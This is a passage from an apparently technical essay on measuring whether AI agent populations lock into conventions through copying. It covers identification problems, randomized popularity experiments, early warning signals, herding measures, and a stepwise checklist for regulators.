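Shares and payoffs also have to vary separately. In the format game they move together, because A's payoff rises as more agents use it. Near the poor state with 7% A, a 1% rise in the ratio of shares raises the ratio of payoffs by about 0.21%, so an investigator can estimate only the sum a + 0.21b from small fluctuations there. The true values, a = 0.67 and b = 1, fit the data, but so do a = 0.77 and b = 0.5 with a built-in bias that raises the odds of choosing B by about 18%. A population with the true values has two stable states, while one with the alternative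 values has only one. To tell them apart, the investigator needs payoffs to change for some outside reason, such as a fault that makes B less reliable for a week.

The right measure of popularity can also be unclear. On the wiki, an agent's chance of choosing a page was close to the page's share of the last 100 edits, with a slope of 0.87. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, the chance rose about eightfold as recent edits increased from one to ten. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, it rose about 2.3-fold once a page had a few past authors, then stayed flat. A regression on total past authors would have missed most of the effect of popularity.

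### What a resting population reveals

If the shares have stopped changing, a single observation gives an estimate of s. With 7.1% of agents on A, 92.9% on B, and payoffs of 1.21 and 2.86,

s = ln(7.1/92.9)/ln(1.21/2.86) ≈ 3

This assumes the agents have no built-in bias. Agents that ignore popularity (a = 0, b = 1) and favour B by about 5.5 to 1 when payoffs are equal would settle at the same shares, but would have only one stable state.

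The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. Only 7% of agents use A, so its payoff may be hard to measure. An investigator who measured it as 1.10 instead of 1.21 would estimate s at 2.7, just below the 2.79 at which the second stable state appears.

The observation doesn't reveal a and b separately, because Płatkowski and Zakrzewski's resting condition contains only s. Counting switches doesn't help either, because at rest the flows between A and B balance whatever a and b are. But how long the population will stay in that resting state depends on each exponent separately.

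### Many conventions, one stable state

The wiki agents also had to choose between different ways of writing the same thing, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia modelled the chance that an agent used form A as

P = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

where ρ is form A's share of the uses already on the page. The constants μA and μB are the agents' own habits: the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and of writing B when it shows only A. For terms coined on the wiki, the two constants added up to 0.09 on average, so a 10-point rise in a form's share raised its chance of being used by about 9 points.

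This is strong copying, but a straight line with a slope below 1 crosses the diagonal only once, so each pair of forms has a single stable share. The pages still differed, and two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages. Early uses stayed on the page and kept influencing later ones, and editing on most pages stopped within about an hour, long before the shares could settle. Someone who saw only the finished pages might have concluded that each had locked in its own convention.

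### Agents can match without copying

The wiki estimates may also overstate copying, because agents with the same task arrived at about the same time. A page could dominate the latest edits because many agents with the same task were active, and the next agent with that task might have chosen the page without copying anyone.

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called a general version of this difficulty the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether the average influences the members. Suppose 70% of agents at one firm use A, compared with 30% at another. Two explanations fit equally well:

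- The agents don't influence one another. The first firm's other software suits A better, which accounts for all 40 points.
- The software accounts for only 10 points. But each 1-point rise in a firm's share of A raises every agent's chance of using it by 0.75 points, which multiplies the original difference by 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4.

More data of the same kind would not help, because both explanations predict the same shares. Manski's 1991 working paper proves this for a linear model in which everything that directly affects behaviour is the same for the whole group. The investigator also has to know beforehand whose behaviour each agent responds to.

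Knowing which agent switched first isn't enough to tell whether the other copied it, as Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Suppose two agents exchange work because both serve accountants. A new accounting rule makes A more useful, and one agent switches on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The first agent's switch predicts the second's, although neither copied the other. In general, an agent's past behaviour is evidence of its hidden traits, which its partners often share. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people also share surroundings, which can change their behaviour all at once.

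The problem goes away if the investigator can observe the traits that affect either the agents' behaviour or their choice of partners. This is rarely possible for people. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of an online service that matched users on 46 characteristics, and even then the effect of an unmeasured characteristic could have been mistaken for influence.

Agents may be easier to study in this respect, because a log can record an agent's model version, instructions and tools exactly. Comparing agents that match on all three but saw different popularity counts would rule out many of the alternative explanations, though not differences in the jobs they were given.

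### Changing what agents see

The best remedy is to vary the displayed popularity at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in *Social influence bias* (2013), using a news site where users rate one another's comments. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Because the comments given a better rating were chosen at random, they were no better on average than the rest.

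The next person to see a comment with an artificially positive rating was 32% more likely to rate it favourably, and the comment's average rating ended up 25% higher. Artificially negative ratings attracted more negative votes, but a larger number of positive votes cancelled these out. Positive ratings led to herding on some subjects, such as politics and business, but not on others, such as economics and IT. The results of an experiment on one kind of tool might therefore not apply to another.

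*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a similar laboratory test on AI agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the abstracts of 114 economics papers and chose which to read in full. In 20 groups of ten agents, some randomly chosen papers started with five fake selections. Agents picked these papers 60% of the time and the other papers 14% of the time. With only ten agents per group, the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage would last.

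A registry could use this method to estimate the parameter a directly. Suppose 20% of agents in the format game use A, and the registry shows the true share to a random half of newcomers and a share of 50% to the other half. With a = 0.67 and b = 1, about 20% of the first half would pick A, compared with 38% of the second. About 100 independent newcomers in each half would usually be enough to detect this difference. If newcomers followed only their own preferences, both halves would pick A at about the same rate.

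Showing false counts is deceptive. It could also steer users to a worse or less secure tool, and it takes some users away from the makers of other tools. A large enough false count could push the population into a new convention that outlasts the experiment. Hiding the counts is safer. A registry could also use two true counts, showing some agents last week's installs and others the all-time total.

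The groups can also affect each other. Agents that adopt A because of a false count raise its real share, which gives their partners more reason to use A. To measure the effect on a whole population, the experimenter has to randomise whole groups that rarely deal with one another. All the copies of an agent that one firm controls should be in the same group.

AI agents allow another test that would be impossible with people. An operator with complete logs can rerun an old decision, changing only the install count in the prompt, without affecting any real job. The operator has to run each version many times, because a model's decision can vary on the same input. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. Rerunning also requires the original model, which the provider may have replaced.

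When experiments are impossible, researchers can study events they did not cause, such as an outage that hides a registry's counts or a provider changing its agents' default format for reasons unrelated to popularity. If other firms' agents then change too, that is better evidence of influence than a correlation in ordinary records, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

### Concentration

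Heavy use of a few strategies is the easiest sign of lock-in to measure and one of the weakest. In Chupilkin's main experiment, agents in five groups of 100 saw how many earlier agents in their group had picked each paper, and agents in another five groups did not. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets equal attention and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it, was 0.84 with counts and 0.75 without them. Choices were therefore already concentrated when agents couldn't see what others had picked.

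Comparing separate groups gives better evidence of lock-in. If a paper was 10 percentage points more popular than expected among a group's first ten agents, it was about 3 points more popular among the next 90 when agents saw counts, but only 0.2 points when they did not. An investigator could make a similar comparison between firms or regions that adopted the same tools independently, although real groups also differ in other ways.

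### Slow recovery and other warning signs

Ecologists have proposed several signs that a system such as a lake or fishery is close to a tipping point. As its current state becomes less stable, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Its fluctuations then grow larger, and each measurement becomes more similar to the one before (higher autocorrelation).

For agents that follow the attractiveness rule, we can calculate the speed of recovery. Suppose each agent reconsiders once per round on average, and a disturbance raises the logarithm of pA/pB by a small amount x. Popularity then raises the log-odds of choosing A by ax. Payoffs raise them by bex, where e is the percentage rise in vA/vB for each 1% rise in pA/pB. New choices are therefore off by (a + be)x, and the disturbance shrinks at a rate per round of

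1 − a − be = (1 − a)(1 − se)

Recovery is slow if either factor is small. The second factor reaches zero when a stable state is about to disappear, which the warning signs are meant to detect. But the first factor is small whenever a is close to 1, because agents then mostly reproduce the existing shares, including any recent disturbance.

The table shows the format game's mostly-B state at several sensitivities, with b = 1. The last row is for a population with constant payoffs and a = 0.97, which has only one stable state.

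| Population | Rounds until 37% of a disturbance remains | Correlation between successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| s = 2.8, close to the tipping point | 35 | 0.97 |
| s = 3 | 8 | 0.88 |
| s = 4 | 5 | 0.82 |
| s = 10, far from the tipping point | 10 | 0.90 |
| Constant payoffs, a = 0.97 | 33 | 0.97 |

The first and last populations look almost the same, although only the first could tip. Recovery is also slower at s = 10 than at s = 3, even though the convention is far more secure. So these signs can't identify settled lock-in. At best, they suggest that a convention may be about to end.

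*Human Values Matter* (2026) measured autocorrelation in a simulated community of language-model agents. It reports 0.985 under one set of values and 0.958 under another, and interprets the higher figure as a sign that the community was closer to a tipping point. A difference in how the agents respond to one another could produce the same pattern.

Early warning signals have a discouraging record in ecology. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plankton in nine lakes and found that most indicators did no better than chance. Only four of the 18 plankton communities had gone through the kind of transition the theory describes.

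*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five honeybee colonies that collapsed with five that survived. It scored each indicator by how often it ranked a collapsing colony above a surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5. With daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32, autocorrelation 0.48 and average temperature 0.57. In the paper's simulations, the usual warning signs took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant. A population of agents may produce data much faster, but providers may also change the agents' models several times before a trend becomes clear.

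False alarms are common too. In simulations reported in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), catching 90% of the real cases meant a false-alarm rate of about half. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signs without having a critical transition. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that the signs can also be absent before a real shift, because some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first.

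Testing the signs only on past collapses makes them seem more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations under constant conditions and selected 266 that had collapsed by chance. These were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, because a chance run towards the tipping point looks like a trend. Tests on agents should therefore include populations that never left their conventions.

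### Herding measures from finance

Financial economists use the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure to gauge whether traders act together. It takes the share of active traders who bought a given asset in a given period, finds how far that share is from the average across all assets, and subtracts the gap that chance alone would produce. If eight of ten traders bought an asset when the average share of buyers was 50%, the gap is 0.30. Ten independent traders would produce an average gap of about 0.12, so the measure is about 0.18. Researchers then average the results over many assets and periods.

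Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this measure to agents trading in live markets or measured the correlation between their positions. The data exist for some public contests, where anyone can check the agents' trades on a blockchain.

These measures don't distinguish copying from a shared response to the same news, and they could miss lock-in completely. Suppose we treat switching to A as buying and switching to B as selling. A population at rest has equal numbers of buyers and sellers, so the measures would be about zero even with 93% of agents stuck on B. They could detect a convention forming or collapsing, but detecting an established one requires other tests.

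### A sequence of checks

Suppose a regulator finds that 93% of agents use format B and suspects that A would be better. The cheapest checks come first.

1. Find out who makes the choice. If three firms set the format for nearly all the agents, ask them why they use B and what would make them change. Estimating how individual agents copy would be a waste of time.

2. Compare A and B on the same jobs, including jobs where the partner also uses A. If B still does better, there is no reason to move the population. If an instruction requires B, see what agents choose without it.

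3. Collect the records and estimate a, b and the built-in bias. Report every combination that fits reasonably well, and say which of them imply a second stable state.

4. Rerun logged decisions with different popularity counts. If the choices don't change, displayed popularity is probably not what keeps agents on B. They may still be matching their partners, which the operator can test by rerunning decisions with a history of partners that use A.

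5. If the counts do matter, hide them from a random set of groups, starting with jobs where a mistake is easy to reverse. Decide beforehand what level of failed handovers would end the trial.

6. Test for the second stable state directly. Choose several groups that mostly deal with their own members, and publish the predicted tipping point. In a random half of them, pay enough agents to use A to pass that point, then stop paying. If those groups stay on A while the others stay on B, both conventions are stable under present conditions. If they drift back, the payments may have ended too early or B may be the only stable state, and a second trial with a larger share of A can help to tell which.
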